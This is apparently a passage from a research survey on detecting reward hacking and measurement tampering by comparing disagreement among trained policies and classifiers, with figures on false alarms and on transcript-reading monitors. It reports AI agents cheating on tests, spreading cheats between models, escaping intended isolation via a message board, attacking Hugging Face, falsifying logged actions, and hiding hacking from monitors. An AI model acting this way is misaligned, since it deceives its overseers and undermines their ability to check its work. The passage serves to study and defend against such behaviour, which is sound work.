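He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. Its reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, the environments the system chose led to better rewards than random environments or those with the most crowded roads (p < 0.05). One of the revealing environments was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

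They also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own university, who produced 36 reward designs in all. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road, and the system's choices led to the fewest on average. It also found problems that the count did not cover, such as a car narrowly avoiding a collision.

An expert must spend time revising the reward for each proposed environment. The system also needs a lot of computation, because it must plan a route for every candidate reward in every environment it considers. It can only propose environments from the set that the designers supply, so if none of them contains a vase, it will never prompt the expert to consider vases.

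### Asking about the clips that divide an ensemble

People usually find it easier to compare two examples of behaviour than to write a reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on such comparisons and used disagreement among three learned reward models to choose which comparisons to ask for. They generated ten times as many pairs of video clips as they planned to show people, then showed the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

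*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures this variation as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that rank the first clip higher. With three models, a two-to-one split scores 2/9, or about 0.22, and full agreement scores 0.

Collecting the comparisons took little time or money. Each one took a person 3 to 5 seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. For Atari video games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

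But choosing comparisons by disagreement did not reliably help. Some tasks went better when Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons at random. They describe the disagreement rule as a crude approximation and suggest instead estimating how much each answer would improve the agent.

Continuing to ask people questions as the agent learned mattered more. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward models captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. A learning policy keeps reaching new situations, and an ensemble can't flag disagreement about clips that the policy hasn't yet produced.

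Later results are also mixed, though more positive overall:

- *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that disagreement beat random choice for a simulated running robot at every budget tested. The advantage was largest with 50 initial comparisons. With 25, the ensemble was probably too poorly trained to identify useful questions, and with 100 the reward model was already good.
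- *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found an improvement on some robot-arm tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and no difference on others.
- In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), disagreement-based questions sped up learning for a simulated walker.
- *LEMUR* (2026) picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. This gave a modest gain, but random choice achieved most of the same performance without the extra computation. The amount of behaviour that each question covered mattered much more.

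Gleave and Irving likewise found that, for language reward models, using disagreement to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random. DivDis had more success with this approach, probably because it had first trained its heads to differ.

Questions chosen by ensemble disagreement also never test for errors that all the reward models share. If every model rewards the sensor's light, they will all score a film of the delivery robot tripping the sensor higher than a film of some other failed delivery, so nobody will be asked to compare the two. Designers who choose some of the questions at random have a chance of seeing that pair.

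## Does disagreement reveal tampering with rewards or measurements?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that designers can in principle fix other kinds of reward hacking by improving the reward model, but tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. A false entry in the sensor's log would also mislead every reward model that reads the log, so the entry alone would not cause them to disagree.

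### When tampering earns the most

Tampering often earns more reward than honest work because the score no longer depends on doing the task. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. No honest policy could beat that score, so better training would make it more likely that every agent ends up tampering.

Let H be the highest reward for honest work and T the highest reward for tampering. A near-optimal set with tolerance ε contains both kinds of policy only if

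|T − H| ≤ ε.

Suppose the designers put a cover over the sensor's cable, and the robot needs m steps to open it. Tampering then earns 9.9 − 0.1m, while the best honest route still earns 9.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the set contains both kinds of policy only when m is 6, 7 or 8. If the cover takes fewer steps to open, every near-optimal robot tampers, and if it takes more, every near-optimal robot delivers the parcel. The robots agree about tampering in both cases, so the designers cannot infer from the agreement which case they are in.

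The gap usually grows when the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. Suppose the robot works for 480 steps and needs 16 for each round trip. An honest robot makes 30 deliveries and earns 300 − 48 = 252. A robot that trips an uncovered sensor at every step earns 4,800 − 48 = 4,752. The tolerance would have to be about 95% of the best reward to include the honest robot.

### When only some robots find the cable

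Training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward. If the cable is hard to discover, some robots will trip the sensor while others are still delivering parcels, and comparing them will reveal the tampering.

If a share p of the robots has found the cable, the probability that two randomly chosen robots differ is 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, so comparing training runs is most informative when about half of them have started tampering. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance of finding the cable in each round of training, and always uses it afterwards. The table shows the probability that a group of five contains both honest and tampering robots.

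| Rounds of training | Chance that a given robot tampers | Chance that five robots are split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 69 | 50% | 94% |
| 300 | 95% | 22% |
| 500 | 99% | 3% |

A designer who compares only the finished robots, after 500 rounds, will almost certainly find that all five agree. Saving copies of each robot throughout training avoids this problem and lets the designer compare a robot with an earlier version of itself, which may still have been delivering parcels.

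Agreement early in training isn't reassuring either. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) found no reward hacking in some short training runs, but warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Its runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the study it extends.

Real training runs can start to hack at different times even when their settings are identical. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small language models solved programming problems with a known loophole. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings, the average error was about 24%.

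More attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, since a rare trick is more likely to appear and earn a reward. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. The researchers' simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%. A designer could use this kind of forecast to decide when to compare runs, but only for a loophole they can already detect.

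It is also hard to predict which trick will come to dominate. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems, with other language models as judges. In 5 of the 12 main runs, the dominant trick was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the model had used most at the start. The model exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a successful trick gave about 2.6 times as strong a training signal as on easy ones. Comparing policies only on easy problems could therefore miss the hacking.

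Policies can disagree even when all of them are cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, taught four language models facts about a flawed programming test and then trained them to pass it. All four learned to cheat. Two came to rely mainly on one trick and a third on another, while the fourth adopted the first trick later and used it less. A designer comparing their programs would see disagreement, but mostly about how to cheat. The researchers identified the cheating by running the same programs through a stricter test without those flaws.

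### Raising the price of tampering

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) measured how the cost of tampering affects a group of agents. Each agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It also earned a total reward of up to 0.75 per run for relieving three artificial "needs", which it could do by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Some agents had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero without their having to do any of these things.

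Across four settings, only 2 of 80 agents with the extra action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment, none of the 20 agents with the action learned the task, while all 20 without it did. Metoyer then penalized the agents in one of the settings each time they used the action.

| Cost per use | Agents that solved the task | Agents that tampered at least once per run | Median share of steps spent tampering |
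|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The agents agreed on whether to tamper when tampering carried no penalty or a large one, and disagreed at penalties in between. All seven agents that tampered at a penalty of 0.1 also solved the task, so disagreement was greatest where tampering did little harm. There was almost no disagreement where tampering coincided with failure at the task.

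This is only partly a case of agents converging on the highest reward. With free tampering, the best policies Metoyer found reset the needs once or twice and then solved the task, earning a total discounted reward of at least 1.48. The trained agents typically earned about 0.69. Their actions were close to random, and a random agent would use the extra action about 91 times in a full-length run, so the count of "tampering" agents partly reflects how long their runs lasted. Access to an easy reward seems to have stopped them from learning the task.

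Comparing agents only with one another can still mislead a designer. Half of the 20 agents earned between 0.691 and 0.696, so they would look equally good to someone who didn't know that twice as much was possible.

### Telling real success from faked success

When every robot tampers, the designers need a way to judge a single robot's result. One option is to measure it in several ways, such as by adding a scale and a camera at the delivery point. A robot that trips the sensor but leaves the scale empty then produces conflicting readings, even if every other robot does the same. This check fails if a robot makes all three instruments falsely show a delivery.

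Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to test whether a detector can recognise this second kind of robot. Each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome, which the detector does not see during training. The examples fall into two sets:

- In the **trusted** set, the measurements always match the true outcome. In practice, these might be human demonstrations, which the designers understand well enough to rule out tampering.
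- In the **untrusted** set, all the measurements may say yes when the true answer is no. The designers don't know which examples are affected.

The detector has to separate real successes from faked ones when every measurement indicates success. Its score is the AUROC, here the probability that it rates a random real success above a random faked one.

In the dataset "Diamond in a Vault", each example is a short program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Three measurements check the vault's contents for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. A robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, which would pass only the hardness measurement. Of the 20,000 untrusted training examples, 40% are real successes, 10% are faked successes, 35% fail every measurement and 15% pass only some.

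"Generated Stories" contains stories about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and examining transactions. In some stories, the system plans to deceive the auditor instead of making the money.

In a third dataset, the task is to judge whether a text meets a condition, and in the fourth, whether a program is correct. An incorrect program can still pass its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The more elaborate detection methods did worse than simple baselines on the fourth dataset.

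One of the methods directly uses disagreement. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained a simple classifier (a probe) on the model's internal activity to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with mixed measurements. Mixed measurements often come from tampering that only partly worked, so the probe can learn signs of tampering from these failed attempts and be used to look for the same signs when every measurement is positive. If an agent leaves no failed attempts, the probe has no examples of tampering to learn from.

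### ACE and DivDis on the benchmark

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis, the two methods that train classifiers to fit the same labels but disagree elsewhere, on Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories. In the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements say yes" are always both true or both false, so a classifier could learn either. Disagreement on untrusted examples should separate the two. They set ACE's assumed rate of disagreement at 10%, about the rate of faked successes in the data. They also had ACE look for disagreement in only one direction, because tampering in these datasets makes failures look like successes, never the reverse.

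The results are averages over 8 random seeds. The probe for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with an AUROC of 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 1% of the probe on the first dataset and clearly beat the simple baselines on the second. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

ACE did this without using any measurements from the untrusted set, so it might still work against an agent that leaves no failed attempts behind, though neither dataset tests this.

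The scores depend on details of training. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that random starting weights and data order explain much of the difference. An AUROC also doesn't show how many real successes designers would wrongly flag at a given threshold.

These results show that training classifiers to disagree can help them distinguish real from apparent success, but not that a group of trained policies would disagree about tampering. The classifiers judge examples but take no actions and earn no reward, and the researchers wrote or generated the examples without training any AI to tamper. Also, unlike the classifiers, policies trained only on a reward are not trained to disagree.

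A good detector could still catch a group of robots that all tamper, because it evaluates each result separately and does not need an honest robot for comparison. But designers should be careful about adding the detector's output to the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that models trained against a monitor may learn to hide their hacking from it.

### When agents copy each other's tricks

The calculation for five robots assumed that each one finds the cable independently. But models from different developers make many of the same mistakes even without any contact, and agents that work together can also pass tricks to one another.

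Hu and colleagues used two of their cheating models as sources of example programs. They gave another model, which had not been through this training, several of one source's programs that had passed the flawed test on other tasks. This model then wrote a program for a new task. The table shows how often it cheated with each source's examples.

| Second model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
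|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The source model had only 14 billion parameters, yet much stronger models copied it. GPT-5.5 rarely cheated on its first attempt, but on tasks it failed at first, it went on to cheat after receiving feedback 14.5% of the time with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

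The researchers also passed programs along a chain of agents, with only the first agent learning from the source. They worked out when cheating spreads. Let x be the small share of cheating programs among those an agent passes on. If the next agent sees k of them, the chance that one is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent copies a single cheat it has seen, and u the chance that it passes the test when it has seen none. The share of cheats among its own passing programs is then about

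(kθ/u) × x.

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. Suppose an agent sees five programs (k = 5) and copies a cheat 10% of the time (θ = 0.1). On hard tasks, where it passes 25% of the time without cheating (u = 0.25), kθ/u is 5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 2, so a 2% share of cheats would grow to about 16% after three agents. On easy tasks, where it passes 80% of the time without cheating, kθ/u is about 0.6 and the share would fall to about 0.5%. In the experiments, cheating persisted along several chains on hard tasks after the source had left. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted it.

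The researchers asked another agent to combine several agents' programs into one. The final program almost never cheated if at least one of the previously clean agents had also passed the test, but it cheated much more often if none had. Disagreement thus helped most when the group included a working solution from an agent that had not learned to cheat.

### A shared message board

OpenAI's agents spread information on a much larger scale during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem to have acted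 mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

The 1,200 agents were not independent. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and they were sharing discoveries, requests and assignments. It would therefore be badly misleading to treat them as independent and estimate that the underlying model joins such an attack 58% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

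Much of that effort rested on the agents' shared but mistaken assumption that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the cheat would have worked straight away. Agents warned newcomers about the supposed check and hundreds worked on ways around it, but their agreement was not evidence that it existed.

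Some agents also ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. An auditor who assumes that each agent acts to raise its own score would misread this behaviour.

The records were not fully reliable. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained actions that the agents had falsified, though all the cases they found were small tests. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts had lied but could not rule it out.

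The agents' behavior before they found the board is better evidence about the model because, although they had a common origin, they were not yet copying one another. Many had already started looking for ways to cheat, usually because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

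## How often do policies disagree when nothing is wrong?

A warning sign is useful only if it is usually absent when nothing is wrong. Researchers have measured false alarms for detectors that examine a single policy, classifier or transcript, but rarely for groups of policies trained on the same reward. The closest experiment is Polynomaly, a benchmark from Pan and colleagues that tests whether the distance between a policy's actions and a trusted policy's actions reveals reward hacking.

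### A benchmark of 74 policies

Pan and colleagues trained policies of various sizes on five misspecified rewards, four in traffic simulations and one in a simulated epidemic. In one traffic task, the policy controls a car that must merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small policies merge and slow the other cars slightly. Larger ones stop the car on the ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast but leaves the car's passengers stuck. In the epidemic task, the proxy ignores the political cost of restrictions, and larger policies impose them before the public can see much sign of infection.

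One of the researchers compared the policies' true rewards and labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The benchmark excludes the ambiguous policies, which probably makes it easier than a real audit. For each task, the detectors could use a small or medium-sized trusted policy with an acceptable true reward.

The three detectors use the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mean Hellinger distance and the range of the Hellinger distance over a run. The table gives the AUROC for each.

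| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

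The results range from 45.2%, slightly worse than chance, to 88.9%. Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The range of the Hellinger distance does best on the epidemic and worst on the second merging task, so a designer with a new task wouldn't know which detector to trust.

The samples are also very small. The first task has only three acceptable policies, so one false alarm makes the false-positive rate 33%.

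### The score for flagging everything

Pan and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed cases).

They give the highest F1 that each detector reaches at any threshold. One possible threshold is so low that the detector flags every policy. If b of n policies are problematic, this gives b correct flags, n − b false alarms and no missed cases, so

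F1 = 2b / (b + n).

If 7 of 10 policies are problematic, flagging all 10 gives an F1 of 14/17, or 0.824. A detector's highest F1 across all thresholds therefore cannot fall below 0.824, even if its distances are meaningless.

| Task | Flag every policy | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
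| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.842 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 |

Five of the 15 scores, including all three on the first task, only match the score for flagging everything. The lowest possible result here is 0.824, which could be mistaken for a good score.

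Even the higher scores can come with many false alarms. When 9 of 12 policies are problematic, a detector can score 0.900 only by flagging all 9 and 2 of the 3 acceptable ones, a false-positive rate of 67%. The best result, 0.923 on the epidemic, means the detector flagged all 6 problematic policies and 1 of the 7 acceptable ones. That is a false-positive rate of 14%, but with only 7 acceptable policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 58%.

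The F1 scores are only a rough guide, because some of them also conflict with other published figures. An AUROC of 81.0% on the first task means that the detector misordered only 4 of the 21 pairs of problematic and acceptable policies. Some threshold must therefore give a higher F1 than flagging every policy, yet the reported F1 is no higher. On the third task, no threshold could produce F1 scores of 0.646 or 0.842 if 7 of the 23 policies are problematic.

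Polynomaly suggests that action distance reveals some reward hacking. But all five of its rewards are misspecified, so it cannot show how often policies disagree under a well-specified reward. Its detectors also relied on comparison with a trusted policy, which designers often lack.

### When most policies are sound

In Polynomaly, 38 of the 74 policies are problematic. Suppose instead that only 5% of policies are bad, and that a detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 policies, it flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 190 of the 950 good ones. Only 45 of the 235 flags, or 19%, are correct.

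If the same detector were run on Polynomaly's mix of good and bad policies, about 83% of its flags would be correct. A benchmark with many bad policies can therefore make a detector look much more reliable than it would be in practice.

In the 5% case, catching all 50 bad policies would raise the share of correct flags only from 19% to 21%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 20% to 1% instead would raise it to 83%.

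The detector is still useful for deciding which policies to investigate first. Of the 765 policies it doesn't flag, only 5 are bad, or fewer than 1 in 150. A designer with time to investigate the 235 flagged policies would find 45 of the 50 bad ones, but automatically rejecting all 235 would discard 190 good ones.

### Where do false alarms come from?

Many false alarms come from ties, which often arise because the task is symmetrical, as with the delivery robot's north and south corridors. If two robots each choose at random between two equally good routes, they differ half the time. With six such routes, they differ five times out of six, although the reward is just as good.

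The number of ties can be large. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten people competing for five places, six of whom are qualified. There are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to select four qualified people and one unqualified person, all equally good when judged by the number of qualified people selected.

Training reaches only some of these choices. Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care programme and produced near-optimal models in four ways, such as resampling the training data or shuffling its order. Two models from the same method gave a patient the same outcome about 95% of the time, while two selections drawn from all the equally good ones did so about 75% of the time. Methods that reward policies for differing, such as SMERL and DOMiNO, would probably produce more of these harmless differences. A false-positive rate measured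 on ordinary retrained policies may therefore be too low for policies trained with these methods.

Policies can also disagree because their training is unfinished. Two robots that have barely learned the task may wander in different directions even when the reward is correct. Checking that each policy's return is close to the best known return rules out most of these cases, but not if every policy is equally undertrained.

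Testing also adds noise. Suppose two identical robots each go north half the time and south half the time. If a designer watches 20 runs of each, the observed shares of northward runs will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. With 200 runs of each, the average difference falls to about 4 points.

Finally, policies can differ in features that nobody cares about, such as which wall of a corridor a robot follows. Better training and more tests do not remove these differences and can even make them easier to detect, because a large sample can show that a trivial difference is real.

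### Equally accurate classifiers with conflicting answers

Researchers have measured harmless and harmful disagreement together in classifiers, where they call it predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it as conflicting predictions from models that perform almost equally well. They start with a baseline model and consider every model whose error rate is at most ε higher. They then measure two things:

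- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of cases on which any one of these models contradicts the baseline.
- **Ambiguity** is the share of cases on which at least one of them does.

Ambiguity is at least as large as discrepancy, because different models can contradict the baseline on different cases.

One simple example has 100 cases described by two yes-or-no features. The correct answer is yes when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, cannot express this rule. It can get at most 75 cases right, and four classifiers reach that score while getting different cases wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, and on every case at least two of the four disagree.

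All the labels in this example are correct, and the models disagree because they are too simple for the task. Similarly, policies may disagree because their networks are too small or their sensors too poor to solve the task, even when the reward is sound.

Marx and colleagues also prove that

discrepancy ≤ 2 × the baseline's error rate + ε.

A model and the baseline can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 25% of cases, they can disagree on at most 50%, as in the example. If each is wrong on 2%, the limit falls to 4%, so weaker models can disagree more.

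The limit applies only to tasks with one correct answer per case. In other tasks, several actions are often equally good in the same state, so two perfect policies may disagree in every state.

Marx and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from it for more than 17% of people. The choice among all such models affected the predictions for 44% of people.

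*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if a system declines to predict whenever competing models conflict, its ambiguity is the share of cases it declines. For COMPAS, that would be 44% of people, which shows how much work a simple disagreement rule can create. The figure isn't a false-positive rate, because some of the withheld predictions would have been wrong.

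### Setting the false-positive rate in advance

Tests for changes in data offer a way to control false alarms. A hospital may want to know whether a classifier still works on new patients before anyone has labelled their records. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduce a test for this called the Detectron. Like DivDis and D-BAT, it trains classifiers to disagree, but it also measures how much they disagree on ordinary data:

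1. It trains a new classifier to match the original on the training data but contradict it on a small batch of new, unlabelled cases.
2. It trains up to four more, each aimed at the cases that the earlier ones failed to contradict.
3. It records the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier contradicts the original.
4. It repeats the whole process on 100 batches of ordinary data that the original classifier has not seen.
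5. It raises an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than for 95% of the ordinary batches.

The last step sets the false-positive rate at about 5% for ordinary new data. Training gives disagreement so little weight that contradicting the original classifier on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training case right. It should therefore be hard to train a new classifier that contradicts the original on familiar kinds of data.

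Ginsberg and colleagues compared the Detectron with a test based on disagreement among ordinary classifiers trained separately. Both tests had a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows how often each detected a change that reduced accuracy.

| Change in the data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photos of everyday objects | Ordinary ensemble | 23% | 40% | 74% |
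| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | Ordinary ensemble | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Heart patients from other health systems | Ordinary ensemble | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |

On the tissue images, the ordinary ensemble raised an alarm only slightly more often than it would have by chance. Training the classifiers to disagree made a large difference. The comparison for heart patients is less fair, because the Detectron used decision trees there and the ensemble used small neural networks.

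If the new classifiers are trained for too many rounds, they disagree with the original on nearly everything, including ordinary data, so the test can no longer distinguish ordinary data from the data it is meant to flag.

The 5% rate also applies only if the data have not changed. A harmless change, such as a new group of patients on whom the classifier works equally well, might set off the alarm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called D3M. D3M replaces the classifier's last layer with one that represents a range of plausible outputs. It then draws many alternative sets of answers, finds the set that differs most from the classifier's usual answers, and compares that difference with the same measurement on ordinary data.

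One test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The model trained on data from before 2018, and its performance barely changed on later patients. D3M had a low false-positive rate on these patients compared with other methods. In another test, a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52. Its performance fell when patients of other ages were added, and D3M detected the change.

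D3M is less consistent at detecting harmful changes. With 50 heart patients, it detected the change 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. The Detectron detected it 82% of the time, apparently under a stricter false-positive limit. D3M's limit was 10%, while the Detectron figures that Nguyen and colleagues give match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

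### Calibrating a test for policies

For policies, the equivalent of ordinary data is a set of rewards that designers know to be sound. Designers could build simulated tasks simple enough that they can write down the whole intended objective, then train a group of policies on each task and measure the disagreement. If they did this for 100 tasks and set the alarm threshold at the level of disagreement that only five tasks exceeded, about 5% of similar tasks with sound rewards would trigger the alarm.

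The tasks must be similar in the ways that affect harmless disagreement. If the designers calibrate the test in buildings with two equally good routes and then use it in a building with six, they will get too many false alarms. The training method, the number of policies and the amount of testing should also match.

Designers cannot avoid this work by studying the training records more closely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a language model trained with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. Suppose that in one world every accepted answer is correct, and in another some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training produces the same records with the same probabilities. A monitor that sees only these records will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both worlds.

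The test's detection rate therefore equals its false-positive rate. If it catches 90% of faulty checkers, it also flags 90% of sound ones, so a checker that had a 5% chance of being faulty before it was flagged still has a 5% chance afterward. The same argument applies to disagreement among several policies trained with the same checker, since that disagreement would also be the same whether the checker is faulty or sound.

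Disagreement can still be informative across tasks if faulty rewards tend to leave policies more freedom than sound ones do. Designers can check this only by testing rewards whose quality they already know. They can also audit some of the answers directly. Moya and colleagues show that a correction based on audits can make accepted errors rarer and correct answers more common, and they prove that no method relying only on the training records can guarantee these improvements.

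A second precaution is to compare any difference with ordinary variation between runs. Splitting one policy's test runs in half and comparing the halves shows how much results vary by chance, and retraining with a new seed shows how much they vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned groups of five language models in the same way except for the seed. In the most extreme case, harmfulness scores within a group ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A gap of 0.05 between two such models would be weak evidence that anything besides the seed had changed.

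The third precaution is to count only features that the designers named before looking at the results. This removes many harmless differences, but checking a long list of features also creates false alarms. If designers check 20 independent features and each check has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering the rate for each feature to 0.25% brings that chance down to about 5%, but makes real differences harder to detect.

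### Detectors that read transcripts

A monitor can also look at what a policy did. Language models now do this by reading a transcript of another model's work and estimating how likely that model is to have hacked the reward. The transcript contains information that the reward lacks, such as whether a program solves the problem or merely prints the expected answers.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as monitors, without special training, on about 5,000 examples from six public datasets. The table shows the results when the monitors flagged every example they rated at least 50% likely to be reward hacking.

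| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7% | 35.3% |

Grok has the same AUROC as Gemini but more than four times the false-positive rate, even though its results leave out one of the harder datasets. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms at a given threshold.

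These differences matter a great deal when hacking is rare. If 5% of examples are hacks and a monitor catches 90% of them, about 68% of its flags are correct at a false-positive rate of 2.2%, but only 12% are correct at a rate of 35.3%.

The monitors did worse on long tasks that involved tools. Of the monitors tested on every dataset, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of this kind than on the others. The share of hacks they caught was also 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in several other ways, so tool use may not be the whole explanation.

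Small changes to a monitor can affect its performance too. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts raised one small model's AUROC from 77.9% to 84.9% but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 97.7% to 95.0%. A designer should therefore remeasure a monitor's errors after changing the model, the type of task or the format of the transcripts.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three AI coding agents 154 programming problems and kept some of the tests secret. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, which can be a sign that a program hard-coded the expected answers. Human reviewers judged seven of them to be reward hacking, three to be shortcuts that did not fully solve the problem, and four to be legitimate attempts. Of those four, three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

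Four of the 14 flags, or 29%, were false alarms. But the agents wrote about 400 legitimate programs, so the false-positive rate was only about 1%. The two percentages differ so much because most of the programs were legitimate.

Hidden tests also missed three cases in which one agent used a shortcut that passed the visible tests but didn't solve the problem in general.

Gabor and colleagues also used language models to judge the programs. GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 1% and missed 16.7% of the cases that people had identified. In one false alarm, it mistook a legitimate solution for a shortcut because the program contained an adjustable setting. The researchers did not review every unflagged program, so GPT-5 may also have missed cases that they did not identify. They compare these results with METR's tests on longer and more complex tasks, where the miss rate was the same but the false-positive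 rate was 4.6%.

### Are there figures for groups of language models?

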